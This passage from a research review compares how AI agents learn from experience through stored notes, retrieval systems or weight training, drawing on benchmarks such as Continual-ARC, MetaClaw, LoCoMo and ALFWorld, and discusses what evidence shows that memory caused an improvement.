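- **Use.** Qwen sometimes had programs that GLM had written for it. In 22 of the last 50 instances of one stream, it opened a correct program before buying any demonstration, but it solved only 14 of those at no cost. In two of the others, it ran the program on a grid that it had copied incorrectly.
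- **Effect.** Hermes-Agent loaded its skills on nearly every return, but they held mostly general advice, which didn't reduce costs.

### Training the weights with a teacher

To compare learning through notes with learning through weights, Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen with DAgger. Qwen, the student, plays the stream in prime-agent. At each step, GLM, the teacher, writes the reply it would have given in Qwen's position. Training then updates a small set of LoRA weights to make Qwen more likely to give that reply.

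In other runs, GLM played the stream itself and left notes and programs for Qwen, so Qwen had the same teacher but a different way to learn from it.

| What Qwen received from GLM | Share saved, seen | Share saved, held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, with no expert guidance | 0.06 [-0.01, 0.14] | 0.03 [-0.02, 0.07] |
| Notes and programs, with guidance for both models | 0.34 [0.26, 0.42] | -0.05 [-0.10, 0.00] |
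| The same, with all 71 saved files in every prompt | 0.64 [0.55, 0.72] | 0.02 [-0.03, 0.07] |
| Training on GLM's replies | 0.57 [0.48, 0.67] | 0.29 [0.23, 0.35] |

The control in the third row put every file in the prompt, so Qwen didn't have to retrieve any. Qwen then saved about as much on seen tasks as it did after training, but still saved nothing measurable on held-out tasks. Poor retrieval therefore can't explain why these notes failed to generalize.

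DAgger's held-out saving also rose when it learned from more varied work. Lenton and colleagues ran it with two and four users at once, each with 25 different tasks. The saving was 0.29 with one user, 0.40 with two and 0.39 with four. Retraining from scratch on all the data from four users raised it to 0.46 [0.40, 0.53], so the training schedule had probably limited the earlier four-user result.

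The trained model didn't measurably forget tasks it hadn't practised for a long time, whereas some of the weight-training experiments described earlier showed severe forgetting. But each round of training included all the earlier games, and the stream contained only one kind of puzzle.

### How much of the gain was puzzle-solving

Part of the 0.29 came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, Qwen did worse in prime-agent than in a simple loop with no tools.

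| Qwen on the held-out test | Budget used (%) | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in prime-agent | 84.7 | 19 |
| Untrained, in the simple loop | 72 to 74 | 31 to 34 |
| Trained, in prime-agent | 60.4 | 49 |

The trained model's saving on held-out tasks is only about 0.17 when compared with the simple loop. This comparison is rough because the runs used different sampling settings, but it suggests that a large part of the published saving makes up for a handicap the harness introduced.

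Much of that handicap was a failure to reply in a usable form. On the tests, the untrained model ended about two-thirds of its instances without giving an action the software could read, even after two reminders. After training, the figure was 42% on held-out tasks. Training also improved more than the format. The trained model solved about 84% of the held-out puzzles that it played to the end, compared with somewhat under 60% for the untrained model. The puzzles each model finished may have differed in difficulty, so these percentages are only a guide.

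The teacher also had a page of playing rules that the student never saw. When Lenton and colleagues gave this page to the untrained student, the student saved 0.09 [0.05, 0.14] on held-out tasks, partly because it no longer guessed before seeing a demonstration. DAgger saved another 0.19 [0.13, 0.26], so the page accounts for some of the gain, but less than half.

The search for DAgger's settings had also used 23 of the 100 held-out puzzles. Excluding those puzzles made little difference to the saving, which was then 0.27 [0.20, 0.34].

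### Do weights generalize where notes don't?

In these experiments, one method of training weights generalized and the notes mostly didn't. That isn't enough evidence to conclude that weights generalize and notes don't.

The two students received very different amounts of teaching. DAgger trained on 21,047 of GLM's replies, totaling 21.3 million tokens, while the 71 files totaled about 89,000. The replies also addressed positions that the student had reached itself, including its mistakes. The notes mainly described particular tasks, and a description of one rule is little help with another. GLM also wrote Qwen a letter of advice meant to help with unseen tasks, but that saved nothing either. No run retrieved GLM's replies to similar positions and put them in the prompt, which would have compared the two methods on more similar material.

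DAgger also depends on a stronger model whose reasoning is available for training. Lenton and colleagues tried two other ways of training Qwen, and neither worked reliably. Reinforcement learning from the results of its own games stalled after a few early wins. In self-distillation, the student often mistook the teacher's suggested move for one it had already made, and ended up playing worse than before training. Changing the weights therefore does not guarantee generalization.

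Notes could in principle help on new ARC puzzles, because the generators build all 400 rules in ARC-AGI-1's training set from 160 shared functions, such as filling cells or shifting objects. Lenton and colleagues asked GLM to store reusable functions of this kind. It stored 75, but 21 of its 25 programs just called a function that contained the whole solution to one task, and only one function appeared in more than one program. The saving on held-out tasks was -0.04 [-0.16, 0.07].

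Giving GLM the actual functions behind the stream's rules didn't help either, and it used them in fewer than one in ten test instances. GLM also had limited room to improve. With guidance and no memory, it spent an average of 2.60 on each held-out puzzle, including 1.86 on demonstrations. A solver needs at least one demonstration to learn an unfamiliar rule, so GLM could have saved at most about 0.62.

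Another set of ARC experiments gives weak evidence that notes can generalize. In *ARCMEMO*, Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) turned human-written solutions to 160 puzzles into short descriptions of general concepts, with parameters and hints about when each one applies. With these notes, o4-mini's score on 100 other puzzles rose from 55.17 to 59.33. The score without notes had a standard deviation of 3.18 across samples, so the gain could be partly luck. When the researchers put all the concepts in the prompt instead of selecting the relevant ones, the score was 55.17 again. Because people wrote the solutions, the experiment barely tests whether an agent can gather such concepts from its own work.

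A test given only at the end of a stream could also miss a temporary benefit. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own notes on their puzzle stream and tested it along the way. With GLM 5.2, accuracy rose from 22% without memory to a peak of 44%, then returned to 22% after 400 steps. Three other models also improved and then declined. Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates both the rise and the fall, and the puzzles came from a few known families, so the test is closer to Continual-ARC's seen test than to its held-out one.

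Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, offer a theoretical reason why weights might have an advantage. Suppose that a subject has $k$ basic concepts and every task combines two of them, so there are $N = k(k-1)/2$ possible tasks. A store holds solved examples of $n$ of them. The model answers those correctly and gets at most a share $\bar\alpha$ of the others right by reasoning from the examples it retrieves. Its overall accuracy is then at most

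$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

With 20 concepts there are 190 combinations. If the model can use examples to solve half of the combinations it has no stored solution for, it needs at least 152 stored solutions to reach 90% accuracy. A suitable learner that changes its weights may need far fewer than 152 examples, depending on how complex the combining rule is.

The advantage disappears if the model can already solve 90% of new combinations from its prompt, which could happen with a better model or a note that states the general rule. The argument therefore gives a condition under which notes do worse, but it doesn't show that the condition holds on ARC. It also depends on training finding the right rule, which two of Lenton and colleagues' three methods failed to do.

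Results on other tasks are mixed. Xu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that storing an agent's reflections in its weights worked better than storing them as text, especially on new types of question. They also cite Mosbach and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning and examples in the prompt generalized about equally well when the model and data were the same. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, external memory outperformed weight updates over a long series of interactions in a benchmark by Fan and colleagues.

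### Small models on the easiest puzzles

In Continual-ARC, weight training succeeded only with a 9-billion-parameter model on ARC-AGI-1. The intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between separate training runs. Training also cost far more than keeping notes. With one user, it cost about $1,182 for 263 GPU-hours, plus $71 for the teacher's replies.

A stronger model might make better use of notes, as the difference between Qwen and GLM on seen tasks suggests, but it might also have less to learn. On ARC-AGI-1, memory could save GPT-6 Luna in the simple loop at most 50.8 points of the budget at low reasoning effort and at most 26.5 at high effort. Harder puzzles leave more room for improvement, and Lenton and colleagues ran early tests on ARC's two later editions with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

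| Kimi K3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 | Share saved, seen | Share saved, held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 [0.26, 0.48] | 0.01 [-0.02, 0.04] |
| Program library | 0.92 [0.86, 0.98] | -0.02 [-0.09, 0.04] |
| prime-agent as shipped | -0.04 [-0.15, 0.07] | 0.02 [-0.03, 0.08] |
| prime-agent, told what to store | 0.66 [0.49, 0.82] | -0.01 [-0.07, 0.04] |

The pattern is the same as on ARC-AGI-1, again with no measurable benefit on new tasks. Kimi was in effect running at low reasoning effort, so these results don't represent the best that current models can do.

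ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. Prime-agent solved 65.8% of the stream's levels, compared with 25.8% for the model in the simple loop. It solved the same share with its memory wiped before every level, so the advantage came from its tools and way of playing rather than from experience of earlier levels. Lenton and colleagues haven't reported results for trained weights on either of the harder editions, and their Qwen student is still too slow to play the games.

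## Why the same kind of memory wins on one benchmark and loses on another

In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) ran two harnesses, Claude Code and Hermes-Agent, with their built-in memory on two benchmarks. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Code scored 91% on LongMemEval-S and Hermes-Agent scored 51%. On MetaClaw, a benchmark of 30 simulated workdays, Hermes-Agent led by 74.0% to 64.2%.

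Some benchmark results only appear to conflict, because the papers compare memory with different baselines or test different abilities. The table shows how much the main benchmarks differ.

| Benchmark | What the system gets | What it must do | Feedback | Compared with | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, LongMemEval | A finished history of conversations | Answer questions about it | None | Full context or plain search | It finds and uses what people said |
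| MemoryAgentBench (forgetting), Memora | A history in which facts change | Answer from the current facts | None | Full context or plain search | It replaces outdated facts |
| BEMULA | Dialogues with requests to forget | Withhold one fact and keep the rest | None | The same dialogue without the request | It acts on a request to forget |
| MemoryBench | Past tasks with users' reactions | Do new tasks of the same kinds | Comments, likes and copies | No memory or plain search | Feedback improves familiar kinds of work |
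| MemoryArena | Linked subtasks | Use earlier results in later steps | Results of its own actions | Full context or plain search | It carries results forward |
| Continual Learning Exam | Linked professional assignments | Pass each level to reach the next | Failed categories, in one of two runs | No run without memory | It completes long, linked work |
| Continual Learning Bench | Streams with a hidden structure | Solve each problem | Varies by task | Stateless run | Experience helps later in the same stream |
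| EBR-bench | Repeated plays of one board game | Reach more objectives | Results of play | Two plays without practice | Practice improves play at that game |
| Chen and colleagues' streams | Blocks of different tasks | Learn each kind and keep the others | Success or failure | The starting harness | It learns without losing old skills |
| Continual-ARC | Returning puzzles with new inputs | Solve them with few demonstrations and errors | Right or wrong | Stateless run | Seen test: it kept task rules. Held-out test: it solves new puzzles better |

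### Memory compared with what?

SCLATE is software that runs unmodified agents and benchmarks on one simulated clock, so that a month of work takes a median of 5.9 hours. Jung and colleagues used it to test ten models on MetaClaw's 346 rounds. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the published scores.

| Harness | No memory (%) | Built-in memory (%) | With Mem0 (%) | With Hindsight (%) | With GBrain (%) |
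|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 48.0 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| Hermes-Agent | 50.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 | 64.2 | not tested |

Scores were 4 to 30 points higher with memory than without it in all 70 comparisons. But the three added systems run on top of the built-in memory, so their gains over no memory include its effect. In Claude Code, Mem0 scored 19 points higher than no memory but only 7 points higher than the built-in memory. In Hermes-Agent, its gain over the built-in memory was only 2 points. Across both harnesses, an added system scored below the built-in memory in 11 of 50 cases.

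These results are compatible with Mem0 scoring below full context on LoCoMo and below plain search on MemoryArena, because a memory system can be much better than no memory and still worse than reading or searching the original record.

SCLATE's no-memory agents also weren't fully stateless, because they could still search transcripts of earlier sessions. Gemini 3.7 Flash used this search for 7.6% of its tool calls, compared with at most 1.6% for any other model, and recovered rules from earlier sessions that way. Its no-memory condition was therefore closer to a retrieval baseline. In Hermes-Agent, Gemini scored 73.4% in this condition, higher than eight of the other nine models scored with the harness's memory switched on.

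### SCLATE and Continual-ARC

The Continual-ARC results are harder to reconcile with these. On that benchmark, the memory that comes with three harnesses produced no measurable savings for GPT-6 Luna, yet the memory in one of them, Hermes-Agent, adds 14 points on average on MetaClaw.

The baselines can't explain the difference. SCLATE's baseline has access to old transcripts, which should make memory look less useful, so a fully stateless baseline would probably widen the gap.

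The choice of model is an unlikely explanation too, since GLM-5.3 Flash was tested in both studies. Built-in memory raised its MetaClaw score by 18 points in Claude Code and 13 in Hermes-Agent. On Continual-ARC, in prime-agent, built-in memory saved less than a simple cache of demonstrations. However, no model ran in the same harness in both studies. Testing GLM with Hermes-Agent on Continual-ARC would help to separate the effect of the harness from that of the benchmark.

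MetaClaw has five procedural rules, so one good note can help in many rounds. Continual-ARC's stream has 25 rules, and a note about one is little help with the other 24. An ARC agent that forgets a rule can also request demonstrations and work it out again, so memory mainly saves effort, but an office assistant that forgets a convention may have no way to infer it from the task at hand.

Results also depend on what the harness stores. On Continual-ARC, Hermes-Agent's skills held mostly general advice, which suits tasks where a few rules apply widely. It did far better when the researchers told it what to store, so it could keep and reuse the right material but didn't choose it unprompted.

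Hermes-Agent's built-in memory also has a small size limit and rejects new facts once it is full, so it never stored most of the facts in LongMemEval-S. Adding Hindsight, which has no such limit, raised the DeepSeek model's score from 51 to 74 and GLM's from 66 to 77.

The size limit accounts for Hermes-Agent's loss on LongMemEval-S, but most of Hermes-Agent's lead on MetaClaw is not due to memory. With memory off, the DeepSeek model scored 59.3% in Hermes-Agent and 52.0% in Claude Code. Memory added 14.7 points in Hermes-Agent and 12.2 in Claude Code. The size limit apparently did little harm on MetaClaw but a great deal on LongMemEval-S.

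Continual-ARC therefore conflicts with the claim that the memory shipped with a harness helps in general, but not with the narrower claim that it helps on work governed by a few recurring rules.

### Facts in a graph, strategies for a household

Huang and colleagues removed the differences between harnesses by testing 11 types of memory in one harness and changing only how the memory stored and retrieved experience. They tested three open models on questions from LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, including the latter's version of LongMemEval-S. They also used two sets of agent tasks, with 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and 148 programming problems in BigCodeBench-Hard. For the agent tasks, the memory held successes and failures that the researchers had collected beforehand.

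| Memory, with Qwen3-32B | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | ALFWorld | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | not tested | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Keyword search | 48.7 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 19.6 |
| Embedding search | 58.2 | 54.8 | 27.6 | 18.2 |
| Graph of entities and relations | 68.3 | 62.7 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| Strategies distilled from past attempts | not applicable | not applicable | 32.1 | 17.6 |
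| Training a small set of weights | 39.9 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 14.2 |
| Full context | 66.9 | 19.0 | too long | too long |

*Scores are percentages.*

The graph was best at finding facts in dialogue but barely helped with the household tasks in ALFWorld, where short strategies did best. In this table, training the model's weights came last on LoCoMo and second to last on LongMemEval-S, ahead of only full context, but it came second on ALFWorld. A developer who chose a memory by its LoCoMo score would have picked one of the weaker options for ALFWorld.

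With the other two models, the graph led on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench-Hard as well as on the dialogue benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, so the split isn't simply between dialogue and action. Code resembles dialogue in that a retrieved solution may contain much of what the new task needs. The ranking on ALFWorld also changed with the model. Gemma 4 completed 11 tasks with distilled strategies and 14 with the best methods, a difference too small to rank them.

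Huang and colleagues also varied how many records the system retrieved. Retrieving 20 records instead of one improved every method on LoCoMo. On ALFWorld, retrieving five instead of one lowered the success rate with distilled strategies by about seven points, and both kinds of plain search dropped below the success rate with no memory.

One suggested explanation is that retrieved text draws the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its prompt) away from the current situation. That does no harm when the answer is in the retrieved text, but a household agent needs to know what is in front of it and which actions are possible.

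The measurements support only part of this explanation. The share of attention on retrieved text rose from 0.05 to 0.66 on LoCoMo and from 0.34 to 0.44 on ALFWorld. But on ALFWorld, the share on the task's own context fell only from 0.19 to 0.17, which seems a small change to explain a seven-point drop in success rate. The researchers also measured attention in a different model from the one whose success rate fell.

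The benefit of retrieving more text also depends on how much of the history the system has stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* tested this on LoCoMo by raising the limit on retrieved text from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The F1 score rose by 3.8 points when the store held the whole history, but by only 0.9 points when it held an eighth of it. Two papers can therefore disagree about the value of retrieving more text because one of them used a smaller store.

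### When the history outgrows the window

Full context came within two points of the graph on LoCoMo but scored only 19.0% on the much longer histories in LongMemEval-S. Whether memory beats full context can depend almost entirely on how long the benchmark's histories are relative to the model's context window.

Longer text can raise the score. On MemoryAgentBench's questions about changed facts, full context improved from 27% to 48% as the text grew from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. The longest text no longer fitted in the window, so the software cut off the oldest part, which contained the outdated facts. Graph memory also improved, from 31% to 47%.

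Hu and colleagues found that scores on these questions fall steeply with length. Cutting off old text can't explain the disagreement, because both studies kept the latest part. The studies also used different models and scoring methods, but neither shows which difference matters.

### Do stronger models store less and use it better?

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what to record before it knows what it will need. Its experiments compare how successive Claude models make that choice. A detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), describes an experiment in which models played *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes, with figures for about 10,000 steps of play.

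| Model | Files | Folders | Badges won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | 225 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9, plus a top-level summary | 2 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character. Many went out of date, and at one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without moving in the game. Fable 5 recorded plans, routes and tested rules, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. For instance, after seven failed attempts to catch one creature, it recorded that changing the timing of its button presses had worked.

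The stronger model, Fable 5, stored less and made more progress, but this doesn't show that storing less caused the progress, because Fable 5 is also a far better player in other ways. Testing each model with the other's notes, or with none, would separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the model's skill.

Anthropic's results on the database task from Continual Learning Bench also show differences in how models use notes. Each question began a new session, and only a directory of notes carried over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered guesses it hadn't checked, while Claude Opus 5 usually recorded a rule and the evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering nine times out of ten, and Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time.

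Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes and test its guesses almost doubled its score. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives figures of 0.364 and 0.641 for what appears to be the same experiment. Detailed instructions could hurt stronger models. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of having a memory when told to record only failures.

These findings may explain why Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Opus 4.7 on Continual Learning Bench. The version of Sonnet that led the results had the full history in its prompt, so it never had to decide to open a file. A model that rarely consults its notes can still learn well from text already in its prompt.

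A stronger model can also have less to gain from memory. Without memory, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on the database task. With memory, all three scored about the same, so Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained less, although their notes were at least as good.

A model may also be too weak to use what it stores. In Claude Code, Mem0 raised the ten models' MetaClaw scores by 14 to 30 points, but it added only 5 points for the small Qwen3.5-4B over the first 20 days. After Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on those days, using Claude Code and Mem0, the gain from Mem0 on the same days grew to 15 points. On the last ten days, which the model hadn't trained on, the gain rose from 1 point to 5 in Claude Code. In Hermes-Agent, Mem0 gave no advantage before training, and after training the model scored 2.5 points lower with Mem0 than without it.

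### Searching the record or organizing it

In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) argues that systems lose useful information when they compress experience before knowing the next task. Kumar's company, Hatchery, instead lets an agent query a complete log of past events. Kumar reports that this matches or beats specialized systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that "dreaming" (reviewing and rewriting notes between sessions) adds nothing with strong models.

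Anthropic found that dreaming improved answers when combined with search. Claude Opus 5 agents worked through about 350,000 company documents in 128 sessions and built a wiki, a set of linked summary pages. On 25 questions about the documents, answers met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the wiki alone, and 61% with both.

The type of question may explain much of the disagreement. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from several files, the wiki met 87% of the criteria and search met 73%. On another task, where a single file usually held the answer, the wiki gave no clear advantage. Many recall benchmarks test facts found in one or two places, which suits a search of the log. On such benchmarks, how a system writes its records may matter less than how it finds them. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM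 Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of retrieving them and found that retrieval was the dominant factor on LoCoMo.

Neither company is neutral, and a difference of eight points on 25 questions could be partly chance. A Korean summary of Anthropic's research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), notes that the experiments it covers used different models, data and scoring, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

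The resources a memory system uses can reverse the choice even when the scores agree. The wiki saved about 20,000 tokens per question, but building it first took 128 sessions of work. That work is much easier to justify for documents that people consult every day than for 25 questions. In another case, the wiki grew to 1.77 times the size of the documents it described.

Most speed comparisons leave out the time needed to write the memory. In Huang and colleagues' tests on LongMemEval-S, this took roughly 16 hours for the graph and mostly less than an hour and a half for plain search. Answering each question then took 194 seconds with the graph, compared with 7 for keyword search. A lawyer may accept these delays for the graph's 13-point lead, but someone waiting for a chat assistant may not.

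### The order of tasks and the choice of score

Few studies run the same tasks in several orders, so the evidence on order is indirect. Mixing task types in Chen and colleagues' compound stream removed most of GEPA's gain. MetaClaw has a different problem because its later days are harder. In Claude Code, Qwen3.5-4B without memory or extra training scored 37.4% on the first 20 days and 9.2% on the last 10. A falling score over that month therefore wouldn't show forgetting, and a helpful memory could still appear to get worse.

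Results also depend on how researchers divide a stream into training and test data. When Jung and colleagues trained the same model in Hermes-Agent with Mem0 on days 1 to 20, its score on the later days rose by 7.6 points, which could be chance. When they instead trained it on the first two-thirds of each day, its score on the remaining rounds rose by 20.2 points. Both tests used rounds that the model hadn't trained on, but only the first used new and harder days.

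A benchmark's scoring method also determines which benefits it can detect. On Continual-ARC, GLM solved nearly every returning puzzle with or without its saved rule, but it spent less than half as much when prime-agent gave it the rule. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would miss most of that difference. MemoryArena's all-or-nothing scoring of travel plans also hides differences, because memories of very different quality all score zero.

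### Evidence that memory caused the improvement

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes standards for deciding what conclusions a result supports. It starts with the gain over a stateless run, then adds comparisons to separate the possible causes of that gain. A full-context run tests whether the agent simply benefited from seeing more text. Plain search over a fixed record tests whether updating the memory added anything. A run with the same amount of computation tests whether extra model calls produced the gain. SCLATE doesn't hold computation equal, because Mem0, Hindsight and GBrain make their own calls to the model.

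The timing of the tests matters as well. One score at the end of a history shows that the system can use the history, but not when it learned something or whether it had lost and recovered it. The paper prefers to test the same ability before the relevant experience, right after it, and again after later experience. The share of a gain that survives is

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\Delta(d,m)}{\Delta^0}$$

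where $\Delta^0$ is the gain right after learning and $\Delta(d,m)$ is the gain after a delay $d$ and an amount $m$ of intervening experience. If a lesson first raises a score from 50 to 70, and the agent later scores 62 while its stateless score is still 50, the agent has kept 12/20, or 60%, of the gain. The measure applies only if the first gain was positive. Otherwise, a system that never learned would look like one that forgot.

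Chen and colleagues' streams come close to this design because they test every kind of task after each block. Continual-ARC gives better evidence about transfer because it has held-out tasks, but it tests them only at the end. So a benchmark can give good evidence about one outcome and very little about another.

For transfer, the paper separates three cases: repeating the same task or a near copy, solving a new variant of a familiar task, and using shared structure in a different kind of task. It recommends removing duplicates and leaked answers, and reporting how often experience worsens performance on the new task.

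### Can looking something up count as learning?

One objection to these standards is that looking something up can be part of learning. Suppose an agent records that a form loses its data unless the user ticks a box first. Months later it meets a different form, retrieves the note, checks for a similar box and avoids the mistake. Like a person who keeps a notebook of lessons and follows it, the agent has applied experience to a new case, which is what people usually mean by learning.

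The objection is right that where a system stores knowledge doesn't determine whether it has learned. The CLE Team's formula allows learning in either the weights or the stored state, and a comparison with a stateless run works for both. A benchmark that didn't count improvements involving retrieval would exclude most of the systems these tests were built to compare.

But improvement over a stateless run is not enough to show learning, because a system can also improve by storing material it has already seen. The demonstration cache in Continual-ARC beats a stateless run on familiar puzzles, although the cache contains no rule.

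These systems differ in when they generalize. The system with the program library works out a rule when it writes the program, and later only has to run it on a new grid. With the cache, the model generalizes when it reads the stored examples, using an ability it had before the stream began. The agent with the note about the form may do some of both, depending on whether it wrote a broad lesson or a description of one page.

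A benchmark can test these possibilities by changing what the memory contains. If the agent still performs well after the tester removes the closest past case but keeps the general lessons, it wasn't just copying that case. If plain search over the raw record does equally well, writing the lessons added little, although the agent may still have benefited from its experience. Testing on a different kind of task shows how widely the lessons apply.

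None of this sharply separates retrieval from learning. The same problem applies to weights, since a trained model can memorize an answer without learning the rule behind it. Measuring how far the benefits of experience extend from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones allows systems to be compared without making that distinction.
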